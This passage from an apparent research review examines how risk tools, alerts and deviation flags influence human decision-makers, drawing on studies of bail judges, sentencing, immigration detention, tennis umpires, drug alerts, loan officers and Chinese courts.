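The other comparison looked only at defendants near the cutoff of 14 points. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are almost equally risky, but after the law only those with 13 came with a recommendation for leniency. The lenient rate was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cutoff. Some of this gap had other causes, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants below the cutoff, and those just above it were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences already existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, from a base of 16%.

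The law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, and some judges had not been hearing it before, so part of the measured effect may come from the label rather than the recommendation. Albright estimated how often judges had already been hearing the label by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. A low rather than a moderate label raised the lenient rate by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges respond to the label in the same way whenever they hear it, they were already hearing it in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

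| Cases compared | Lenient bail before the law | Estimated rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and moderate-risk cases | 31% | 15 points | About 50% |
| Cases near the cutoff | 16% | 6.2 points | About 40% |
| Cases near the cutoff, allowing for newly heard risk levels | 16% | 4.6–6.2 points | 30–40% |
| Misdemeanours with no risk factors | 66% | About 15 points | 22% |

(The 16% in the table is the rate for defendants just above the cutoff.)

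The last row covers first-time defendants on minor charges. A judge hardly needs a tool to see that their risk is low, so the label should have added almost nothing. Lenient bail still became much more common for this group.

The estimates have weaknesses. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had changed its formula that March. The law was also about 150 pages long and required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright removed those offences from the data, but another part of the law could still have affected bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants in particular.

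The recommendation also departed from judges' existing practice. It favored lenient bail for 90% of defendants, when only 32% had been getting it. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching existing practice would have recommended leniency only for scores below 4. A deviation flag built from these judges' past decisions would therefore have discouraged much of the leniency that the legislature was trying to encourage. The same risk scores could have supported either tool, so the direction in which a tool pushes people depends on who chose the reference pattern and what they wanted.

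The Kentucky results are therefore strong evidence that a recommendation can move judges' decisions towards it, even when they can override it with a few spoken words. Albright counted bail decisions but not missed court dates or new arrests, so the results don't establish whether the money bail that judges stopped requiring had been justified.

Overriding the recommendation can seriously harm a defendant who did not need to be in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man in Fayette County who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he couldn't pay the $7,500 bail a judge set in 2018. But a single case can't show whether the judge was right about the risk.

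### Why few more people got out of jail

Other figures from Kentucky make the law look almost ineffective. Megan Stevenson was the first to study it, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) summarize her results. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by only four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the reform.

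Albright measures whether the judge required money bail, while Stevenson measures whether the defendant was released. A defendant who would have paid bail gets out either way, though a lenient decision may save their family a lot of money. If judges were most willing to drop money bail for these defendants, lenient decisions could rise sharply without much change in the jail population.

A 50% increase from a low base leaves most decisions unchanged. The median Kentucky judge still granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, overriding the recommendation nearly two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted such release to more than 70% of these defendants, and others to almost none. Conformity pressure can therefore shift decisions on average and still be too weak to make them nearly uniform.

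The later decline in releases doesn't prove the recommendation stopped working. Kentucky replaced its risk assessment in July 2013, and other things may have changed by then. Albright's data end at that point, so they can't settle the question.

### Virginia judges who went easy on the young

Virginia is a clearer case of judges resisting a tool for their own reasons. In 2002 it adopted a statewide risk assessment to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders least likely to reoffend and divert them from prison or jail. The tool applied only to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended prison or jail. If they scored below the cutoff, the judge was advised to give a lighter sentence, such as probation. A separate tool for sex offenders allowed longer sentences for those with high scores.

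Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just above and just below risk-score cutoffs. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders whose scores were just high enough to raise the top of their recommended range were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were 34% longer. Since offenders on either side of a cutoff are very similar, these differences show that the recommendations influenced judges.

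Yet fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion received it, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges did not find the scores useful. The decline also resembles that of the Philadelphia drug alert, whose effect faded over the months of the trial. The share of eligible offenders who were locked up did not fall, because longer and shorter sentences cancelled out. There was no robust evidence that reoffending declined.

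Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges often deviated from it by treating them leniently. Full compliance would have raised the incarceration rate of young offenders, relative to older ones, by 15 percentage points. The actual rise was 4 points, about a quarter of that.

Whether that leniency was justified depends on the standard. Measured by reoffending, much of it looks like a mistake, since the judges were sparing people at higher risk. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because young offenders seem less to blame. By that standard, the tool's recommendations were wrong. Flagging each lenient sentence for a young offender as a deviation would have correctly identified the pattern, but it would not have helped settle which standard should apply.

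In simulations for the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young. Judges' freedom to deviate therefore protected young defendants while keeping other, lower-risk people in jail.

Racial disparities did not detectably change across the state, but they grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges were more likely to overlook a high score when the defendant was white. Simply allowing more overrides would not have removed the second problem, because judges' uneven use of overrides was part of it.

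The sex-offender tool could only authorize longer sentences, but average sentences fell after its introduction. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than needlessly locking someone up. A low score may have shielded lenient judges from blame, even though it came with no recommendation for leniency. If so, a tool can push decisions in a direction its designers did not intend, because people will use its output to defend the decisions they already prefer. But the number of sex offenders was small, and this explanation is a hypothesis that the study did not test.

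### Immigration officers and a tool that stopped recommending release

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia answered to voters or legislators, but nobody supervised their individual decisions. The US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers who decide whether to detain or release people facing deportation do have supervisors. ICE's risk tool used to recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, the agency removed the release option and cut the rate of referrals by two-thirds. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

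Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made shortly before and after the software changed. The share of people released, with or without a bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. People arriving in early June were presumably much like those who arrived in late May, so the software change probably caused the fall.

Officers could have made up for the missing release recommendations by overriding the new detention recommendations, but they did so only slightly more often than before. When they did, supervisors were more likely than before to overrule them and order detention. The tool reduced releases first by discouraging officers from overriding it and then by giving supervisors a reason to overrule the few who did.

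Before the change, the officers had overridden the software's release recommendations well over half the time, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. The blame channel predicts this in an agency where the mistake people fear is a release that goes wrong. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain why they deferred so much more to detention recommendations than judges do.

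Of these studies, this one most resembles an office where a supervisor sees each deviation. It also provides better evidence than most that the pressure affected reasonable decisions. The agency had not learned that the people it used to release were dangerous or likely to disappear. A few days earlier, the same tool would have recommended releasing some of them. By the tool's earlier standard, the officers were now forgoing justified releases.

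The drop in releases was consistent with ICE's new policy, because the agency wanted more detention. Hausman had no figures on how many released people later failed to appear or committed crimes, so he couldn't judge the drop by its outcomes. He also couldn't separate the effect of removing the recommendation from the effect of changes made to the tool's flight-risk scores on the same day. To the officers, though, the policy change looked like a routine risk assessment. Hausman argues that agencies should make such changes openly.

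Another police study that Hausman cites had a more encouraging result. When the New York City Police Department required officers to document street stops more fully, they made fewer stops, and a larger share of searches turned up contraband. If officers searched people in the same way as before, the stops they gave up must have been less likely than average to turn up contraband. The rule required officers to give reasons, though it did not compare their stops with a reference pattern. It seems to have discouraged mostly weak decisions, although some of the lost stops would have turned up contraband.

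### Bail judges near an election

As described earlier, bail judges who were about to face voters followed recommendations to detain much more often and returned to their usual rate afterwards. According to the study's appendix, Angelova and colleagues used 38,953 hearings held between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017, and the other 38 worked in the same court at the same time without an election.

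The algorithm recommended detention for 20% of defendants, but over the whole period judges overrode 67% of these recommendations and released the defendant. Each override could look bad in a campaign advertisement if the defendant was arrested again. The two groups of judges heard very similar cases, so a difference in defendants is unlikely to explain why only one group became harsher.

This is convincing evidence that outside scrutiny can push judges towards following a tool. It is less clear whether the releases they gave up were justified. Most of these judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so fewer overrides should have improved their decisions. But Angelova and colleagues found little change in misconduct and concluded that scrutiny from competitive partisan elections would not lead to more effective use of the algorithm.

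The misconduct figures are a crude measure here. Suppose that, just before an election, judges released ten fewer of every 100 defendants whom the tool wanted to detain. Since those defendants made up a fifth of the total, two more of every 100 defendants overall would be detained. If half of them would have missed court or been arrested, misconduct would fall by only one percentage point, which is hard to detect with 17 judges. So "little change" could mean that most of the additional detentions were needless, or that they prevented some misconduct that the study was too small to detect.

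### Tennis umpires, where the right answer is known

Researchers can seldom verify whether a judge's decision was right, but in tennis, cameras record whether the ball landed in or out. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study how people's decisions change when a machine can overrule them.

In 2006, professional tennis tournaments began using the camera system Hawk-Eye to review calls. The umpire calls the ball without seeing the system's output. A player who disagrees can challenge the call, and the stadium screen shows where the ball landed. If the umpire was wrong, everybody sees the call reversed. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only if the challenge fails.

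Some tournaments had recorded ball positions before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure umpires' accuracy before and after challenges were introduced. They combined the camera data with records of challenges to work out what the umpire had first called. Their data cover 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them without review, and about 474,000 bounces. Hawk-Eye, the camera system, has an average error of only 3.6 mm, and umpires have little information beyond the camera data that could make a ball "in" when Hawk-Eye places it out.

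Umpires called more of the closest balls "in" when their calls were subject to review. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

Umpires probably favor calling close balls in because, under the rules, a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct. When the machine overturns a wrong "in" call, the point is usually over and the challenger wins it. A wrong "out" call stops play, so after the correction the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue about that decision too.

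Umpires seem to have minded how unpleasant a reversal would be as well as how likely it was. Among mistakes within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. An umpire who cared only about the chance that a mistake would be corrected would have had a reason to lean towards "out", but umpires leaned towards "in". In the earlier threshold model, this unpleasantness changes the penalty for one kind of error but not what the umpire can see.

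For balls landing within 20 mm of the line, the prospect of correction deterred more correct "out" calls than incorrect ones. The share of these balls called "in" rose from 42.8% to 49.0%, so umpires made about six fewer "out" calls per 100 balls. Judging by the changes on each side of the line, roughly two-thirds of the missing calls would have been correct.

The results were better over a wider band. The table shows mistakes per 100 calls on balls within 100 mm of the line, unadjusted for differences between matches.

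| | Without review | With review, umpire's first call | With review, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called in | 5.61 | 6.19 | 4.10 |
| Wrongly called out | 8.28 | 6.27 | 4.92 |
| All mistakes | 13.89 | 12.46 | 9.02 |

Umpires' first calls became slightly more accurate overall, though after adjustment the improvement of 1.1 percentage points could be due to chance. There was no sign that umpires became careless because the machine would catch their mistakes. The gain seems to have come mainly from rallies, where the ball is slower and extra attention can help. On serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, where umpires may already have been at the limit of what they could see, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. This fits the general expectation that pressure can improve decisions where trying harder makes a difference, but may only change which mistakes people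 make in the most difficult cases.

Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both are equally bad, the umpires' response made the review system more valuable. Almog and colleagues calculate that the response reduced the system's value if a wrong "in" call that nobody corrects does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call. A ratio that high is unlikely in tennis. In medicine or criminal justice, where a missed cancer or a wrongful conviction can be far worse than the opposite error, a similar shift could matter a great deal.

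Review may not have caused the shift, because tournaments did not adopt it at random and nearly all the matches without it came earlier. Among tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was in the same direction but smaller and no longer statistically significant. But calls within matches also fit the researchers' explanation. Umpires became more likely to call later close balls in after the machine reversed a wrong "out" call, and less likely to after it reversed a wrong "in" call, though the first effect was stronger.

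The tennis evidence is less like deviation flagging than the court studies in one respect. The umpire did not know what the machine would show and had no usual decision to conform to, so the pressure was to make the less troublesome call, not to follow a pattern. An official whose unusual decisions go to a reviewer faces a similar choice, because making the usual decision avoids the review. A tool may therefore discourage deviations without ever showing a flag, and an agency that studied only flagged decisions would miss this effect.

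Baseball has started to provide similar evidence. Major League Baseball began letting players challenge ball and strike calls in 2026, and Almog and colleagues cite two early studies of the change. One found that when challenges came mostly from one side, umpires shifted the line they drew between balls and strikes during the game. The other found that umpires made brief adjustments after a reversal.

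## Override records: how often people deviate and how often they are right

Override records cover the deviations that people go through with, whereas trials and natural experiments mostly measure the ones they give up. These records provide the strongest case against protecting deviation, because if people are usually wrong when they go against a tool, a flag that stops them does little harm.

That argument assumes the abandoned deviations were no better than the recorded ones. In the threshold model, people give up the deviations they are least sure about. If more confident deviations are more often right, the abandoned ones should be worse than the recorded ones, which strengthens the case for pressure. If confidence has little to do with accuracy, the two groups should be about equally good.

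### Bail judges against the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues based their finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm on 37,855 bail cases, which 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing court. It recommended detaining everyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. In the election study, which used a different set of hearings, judges overrode 67% of the recommendations to detain. Judges saw the recommendation before deciding and got no separate signal when they departed from it, so the tool is only loosely comparable to a deviation flag.

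A judge may override the tool because they disagree with it about who is risky, or because they want to release more or fewer people than it recommends. Only the first kind of override tests the judge's skill at prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85 of every 100 defendants, they compared that judge with a rule that releases the 85 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants just as the tool does will have the same misconduct rate as the rule, however lenient the judge is.

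The selective labels problem arises because the judge detained some of the people the rule would have released. To get around it, the researchers relied on the court's shift system, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so misconduct among those defendants is close to what the court would have seen if every judge had released everyone below that score. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers fitted a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of cutoffs.

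The conclusion depends heavily on this extrapolation. If we assume nothing about how many of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. The extrapolation puts it at 90%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. A more cautious version, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, still gave at least 87%.

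On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that figure is much less certain.

These are shares of judges, not of overrides, so a judge who does worse than the algorithm overall may still make many overrides that are right. The study also counted defendants as detained if they couldn't pay the bail the judge set, so some judges may have been poor at guessing who could pay rather than who was risky.

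The judges also had little chance to learn anything that wasn't available to the tool. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, a video call that usually lasted less than five minutes. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, so the outcome standard fits their job better than it fits sentencing, where a judge may have other reasons to be lenient with a young offender. In Dane County, by contrast, replacing the judge with the tool would have made cash bail decisions less accurate.

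### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues classed judges as low-skill if they were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, low-skill judges' decisions raised misconduct by 3.5 percentage points, while high-skill judges' decisions lowered it by 1.5 points.

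High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar risk scores and similar facts in the tool's data. They differed in how they used information the tool lacked. Low-skill judges were harsher on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these facts predicted little. They were more lenient than high-skill judges when court staff had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money.

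Low-skill judges also overreacted to bad news. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate barely changed.

High-skill judges set money bail less often and required drug or alcohol measures or supervision more often. If those requirements prevent missed court dates, part of these judges' advantage came from helping the people they released rather than from better decisions about whom to release.

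The two groups had the same override rate, so a supervisor could not tell them apart by counting overrides. Past results are a better guide. A judge whose misconduct rate was 1 percentage point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of their cases was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half. But the estimates were generally too imprecise to grade individual judges reliably.

### Hiring managers, heart patients and a miscalculated score

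Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could overrule job-test results. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers with high override rates made worse hires overall, whereas in the bail court the override rate was unrelated to skill. The hiring study's finding compares managers rather than individual overrides, so a manager who rarely overrules the test may still be right when they do.

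The same review of earlier work cites mixed evidence from medicine. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that measurable differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Some of those departures are probably sound, since people with medical knowledge have a strong incentive to choose well for themselves.

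The clearest evidence that staff can recognise a bad recommendation comes from a child-maltreatment hotline where some risk scores had been miscalculated. According to an earlier version of the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that call workers were more likely to override the incorrect recommendations than the correct ones. As with Maryland's sentencing worksheets, overrides can be judged against the correctly calculated figure.

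Maryland's judges, by contrast, gave different sentences because of the errors. The two results are compatible, because people can resist mistaken advice more than sound advice and still follow some of the mistaken advice. But the hotline result shows a drawback of discouraging all overrides equally, since staff used some of them to keep a software error from affecting a family.

### Drug alerts that doctors mostly ignore

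Doctors override drug alerts far more often than judges override bail recommendations. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, cite a review in which override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. *Safer prescription of drugs* reports that primary care doctors in Catalonia changed their prescriptions after 28% of safety alerts and ignored the rest.

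Such rates are usually a sign of *alert fatigue*, the habit of dismissing alerts without considering them, which people develop when most alerts are irrelevant. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, examined whether each alert was right and whether the doctor's response was. Their emergency department in Seoul produced 39,286 alerts between August 2019 and June 2020, about one for every ten drug orders. The alerts came from written rules about matters such as dose, age and kidney function. They appeared as text before the doctor confirmed the order, and the doctor could carry on without responding.

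A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records behind 382 alerts and judged 28 of the alerts (7.3%) clinically appropriate.

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert appropriate | 13 | 15 |
| Alert inappropriate | 8 | 340 |

(The reviewers could not judge the doctor's response in the other six cases.)

The doctors responded appropriately 92.4% of the time. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have done so about 93% of the time, because about 93% of the alerts were wrong. Habitually dismissing alerts was therefore a reasonable way to save time if all errors are equally serious, but it also made doctors miss more than half of the correct alerts.

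The left-hand column comes closer than almost any other override record to counting justified deviations that people gave up. In 21 cases, doctors gave way to an alert and the reviewers could judge the result. The doctor was wrong to give way in 8 of them, or 38%, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be from 18% to 62%. By the earlier rule, if the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the alerts helped on balance if this share is below half. But the review can't show that the alert caused each change, and the reviewers' agreement on whether doctors had responded well was only 0.28 on the scale where 1 is perfect.

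The 7.3% comes from 20 drug alerts that Park and colleagues chose because doctors often overrode them, expecting these to be the least relevant. They also left out warnings about drug interactions. The figure therefore shouldn't be read as a rate for the whole hospital or for drug alerts in general.

The reviewers also found a serious problem with automatic logs. According to the hospital's log, doctors had followed 182 of the 382 alerts. But when the reviewers checked for the same prescription over the next 48 hours, they found that in 155 of those 182 cases the doctor had dropped the order and then placed it again, which raised the number of overrides from 200 to 355. With the log alone, the hospital would have greatly overestimated how often its alerts changed treatment. Strom's near-hard-stop trial, with its ten-minute limit, could have overstated its effect in the same way.

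### Flags built from past prescriptions

Systems that learn from past prescribing are the closest thing in regular use to the direct case. The best known is MedAware, a commercial product. *Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events* (2019), by Segal and colleagues, reports a 16-month test of it on one hospital ward in Israel. Doctors saw its alerts during ordinary work, alongside an older rule-based system.

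The test of MedAware covered 78,017 prescriptions and produced 282 alerts, and doctors stopped or changed 135 of the orders (48% of the alerts), according to *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* (Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues, 2021). The original study's abstract says 43% of alerts led to changes. Either figure is far above what rule-based alerts usually achieve. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* adds that the hospital's older system produced nearly 100 times as many alerts, while MedAware's alerts led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes, presumably per alert.

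Those changes are a success only if the original orders were wrong. The ward's staff rated 85% of the alerts clinically valid and 80% useful, but the published summary doesn't break down those ratings by whether the order changed. About 56 alerts were not rated useful, so the share of the 135 changes that came from such alerts could be anywhere from zero, if doctors ignored all 56, to about 42%, if they followed them all. The true share seems closer to zero, since doctors are more likely to act on an alert they find useful. However, the raters worked on the same ward as the doctors and may have been more generous to alerts that their colleagues had followed.

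The test also had no control group, and doctors might have noticed many of the problems without an alert, since 60% of the alerts came after the drug had been dispensed, when a change such as a new blood-pressure reading made the order unsuitable. Such an alert mostly tells the doctor that the situation has changed, rather than that the doctor deviated when prescribing, so doctors who respond are more likely to be acting on information than giving in to pressure.

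Two retrospective studies, in which the alerts had not influenced prescribing, support the view that most MedAware alerts have some basis. Saria and colleagues describe a chart review by Schiff and colleagues in which three-quarters of the alerts were valid and 75% of those were clinically useful. That is about 56% of all alerts, almost exactly the share that physicians found useful in the Pittsburgh study. *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) reports that reviewers of records from two Boston hospitals found 92% of a sample of alerts accurate according to the structured data but only 79.7% clinically valid. Broken-leg cases, in which a clinician knows something relevant that the data leave out, would be expected to fall within this 12-point gap.

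A detector can do well in tests and still produce mostly false alarms in use, because real errors are rare. Nagata and colleagues built a model from past prescriptions at a Japanese hospital, using only age, weight and dose. It caught 27 of 31 real dosing errors that pharmacists had corrected in 2019. In a test where half of the prescriptions were artificial overdoses, nearly 99% of its flags were right. But real errors made up only 0.01% to 0.44% of prescriptions, depending on the drug. The test results imply that the model flags about 1.4% of normal prescriptions. If one prescription in 1,000 were an overdose as obvious as the artificial ones, about one flag in 15 would be right. At the highest real error rate, 0.44%, about one in four would be right.

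Few hospitals have tried such systems on working doctors. In *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found ten studies of AI methods for improving drug alerts in hospitals. Only two had put the alerts into practice, and none had tested its model on data from elsewhere. In their more recent review, Hêche and colleagues also describe real-world evaluation as scarce and note that researchers mostly use expert review to evaluate outlier systems.

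### The alert that asks for a diagnosis

In a much larger deployment, 44 doctors in 23 specialties at a hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, used a system called MedGuard during 2023. MedGuard learned from 1.3 billion prescriptions in Taiwan's national insurance database which drugs usually go with which diagnoses. It flags a drug when nothing else in the patient's prescription or chart seems to explain it. Liu and colleagues report that it flagged 10,006 of 438,558 prescriptions, or 2.28%, and that doctors accepted 56.55% of those alerts.

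Doctors could accept an alert without changing the drug. MedGuard suggests diagnoses that would explain the prescription, and Liu and colleagues counted an alert as accepted if the doctor added one of them to the patient's record or made a manual adjustment. For example, a doctor who had forgotten to record a patient's high blood pressure could accept the alert by adding that diagnosis with a click. Liu and colleagues don't report these cases separately from changes to prescriptions. In an earlier two-year study of MedGuard that they cite, doctors accepted 48.88% of alerts, but only 28.08% of the accepted alerts led to a changed prescription, so about one in seven of all alerts did.

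This means that MedGuard in effect requires doctors to give a reason for a prescription but doesn't block it. A doctor with a good reason can supply it quickly, so the alert should seldom deter a justified prescription. However, a busy doctor may accept a suggested diagnosis that is false. When surgeons prescribed colchicine for inflammation after operations, the system suggested gout. When rheumatologists prescribed omeprazole to protect patients' stomachs from steroids, it suggested reflux or ulcers. If a doctor accepts such a suggestion, the patient still gets the right drug, but the false diagnosis enters their record, and a later model trained on those records will learn to associate the drug with that diagnosis.

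The study doesn't say whether this happened. Rheumatologists rejected every alert, which suggests that specialists can resist a tool that is wrong about their field. Ophthalmologists, whose prescriptions are more straightforward, accepted 96.59%. Overall acceptance fell from 72% to 51% during the year. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors had learned to avoid the obvious omissions, so the remaining alerts involved harder cases, but alert fatigue would produce the same decline.

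Nobody reviewed whether the flagged prescriptions had been wrong, and the study did not measure patients' health or what doctors would have done without the system. At least one author is affiliated with AESOP Technology, which makes the system. So there is not yet an independent check of the orders that doctors changed for either MedAware or MedGuard, and that is the evidence this question most needs.

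### Loan officers who know something the model doesn't

The evidence on deviation is more favourable in lending than in bail. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system made the company's lending decisions alone. The company then brought loan officers back, partly because it wanted a wider range of small clients, for whom soft information mattered more. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and records the reasons.

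For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the actual profit with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers' changes increased profit on average. But the difference varied widely from loan to loan, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent, so many of the changes reduced profit.

The officers' written comments help explain which changes worked. Comments on matters such as the borrower's business prospects, family support or the story behind a lawsuit were associated with a profit gain of roughly 0.2 to 0.45% of the amount lent. Signs that an officer's own interests were interfering, such as sharing a home town with the borrower or having approved fewer loans than colleagues, were associated with a loss of about 0.6 to 1%. Officers also did worse at the busiest hours, around national holidays, and when they asked for hard data that the AI had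 already processed.

These are correlations, and an officer may simply have more to write about a promising borrower. The study also covers only approved loans, so its figures leave out any money the company lost when an officer refused a good borrower against the AI's advice.

Still, the contrast with the bail court makes sense, because these officers spent half an hour with each applicant and could ask about anything that looked odd, while the judges had usually decided before they saw the defendant. Override records from a workplace where people learn nothing beyond the tool's data are weak evidence about a workplace where people learn more.

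In July 2024, the company began judging officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, soft information added more to profit and conflicts of interest did less damage. But distrust of the AI and tiredness did more damage, so accountability for results did not correct every kind of bad deviation.

### Officers who adjust the rating before the reviewer sees it

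Sending deviations to a superior can also change what people report. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,568 credit ratings of small firms by 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks between 2006 and 2013. A formula produced each rating from financial data and the loan officer's answers to seven questions about matters such as the quality of the firm's management. The loan officer could then override the rating in either direction by filing a report with reasons. Of the ratings, 8,188 needed a credit officer's approval.

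Loan officers were just as likely to use their discretion when somebody else had to approve their ratings as when nobody did, but they proposed higher ratings. The banks rewarded loan officers at least partly for lending more, but did not reward the credit officers who checked the ratings for this. The credit officers expected inflated ratings and marked them down, but they reversed only part of the inflation, and their review did not make the ratings more informative.

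More experienced officers inflated the parts of the rating that a checker was least able to observe. A checker can easily notice an override because it comes with a report, but probably not a generous answer about a firm's managers. Under review, staff who disagree with a formula may therefore change its inputs instead of overriding it. The log would then show fewer deviations, even though just as many decisions departed from an honest reading of the case. A doctor who enters a convenient diagnosis to satisfy MedGuard would be doing much the same.

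The inflation also hurts officers with a sound reason for a high rating. A checker who expects exaggeration will mark down honest ratings too, unless they can tell them from inflated ones. The checker may therefore undo some of the first officer's justified deviations from the formula.

The evidence is weaker because the banks' own rules determined which ratings needed approval. Almost all ratings needed it at three banks and almost none at two, so some of the difference may reflect the banks rather than the review. The tool is also a formula with a built-in override, rather than a flag based on how colleagues had rated similar firms.

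### Why a high override rate does not rule out pressure

People can override a tool most of the time and still be under considerable pressure from it, because the override rate mainly reflects clear-cut cases, while pressure acts on doubtful ones. In a hypothetical example, a tool flags 100 of a doctor's decisions. The doctor is 95% sure that deviating is right in 80 of them and 65% sure in the other 20. If the doctor would deviate when more than 50% sure without the flag, but only when more than 75% sure with it, the doctor still overrides the tool 80 times but gives up all 20 doubtful deviations. If the doctor's beliefs are accurate, 13 of those 20 would have been right.

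Suppose the hospital adds 300 irrelevant alerts, which the doctor always dismisses. The override rate rises from 80% to 95%, but the same 13 good decisions are still lost. A manager might conclude from the higher rate that doctors are ignoring the system, and make alerts harder to dismiss. That would add to the pressure to conform in doubtful cases, which the override rate doesn't measure.

In the bail data from Angelova and colleagues, judges often overrode the tool but did not ignore it. They released more than half of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, yet release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. The risk score that judges saw also changed from 5 to 6 at that point, which may explain part of the fall.

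An overall override rate also doesn't show which direction the overrides went. In the same court, the officers who prepared the reports could recommend an override if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Some of these overrides may reflect real dangers that the score missed. But the blame channel would also produce this pattern when deviating towards release needs a superior's signature, and the immigration officers' overrides also tended towards detention.

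## Interviews and case reports from courts and public agencies

Interviews and case reports can reveal behaviour that override logs miss, since the logs record only open refusals of a tool's advice. For example, a judge may change a draft to avoid an argument, or an official may never look at the tool. Interviews and case reports rarely show how common such behaviour is or whether the decisions were right. They also cover software in Chinese courts that compares a judge's decision with earlier judgments, the closest thing to a true deviation flag in official use.

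### Why Chinese courts compare judgments

Chinese judges long needed a superior's approval before issuing a judgment. In reforms that began in 2014, the Supreme People's Court ended this practice because it invited improper interference. But the court also worried that unsupervised judges would decide similar cases differently. *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (Meng Yu and Guodong Du, The Diplomat, 2019) explains that comparison with past cases was meant to replace the approvals. If a judgment conflicts with one from the same court or a higher court, the court's president and the head of the judge's division should start a supervision procedure. The comparison was therefore a way to supervise judges from the beginning, as well as to inform them.

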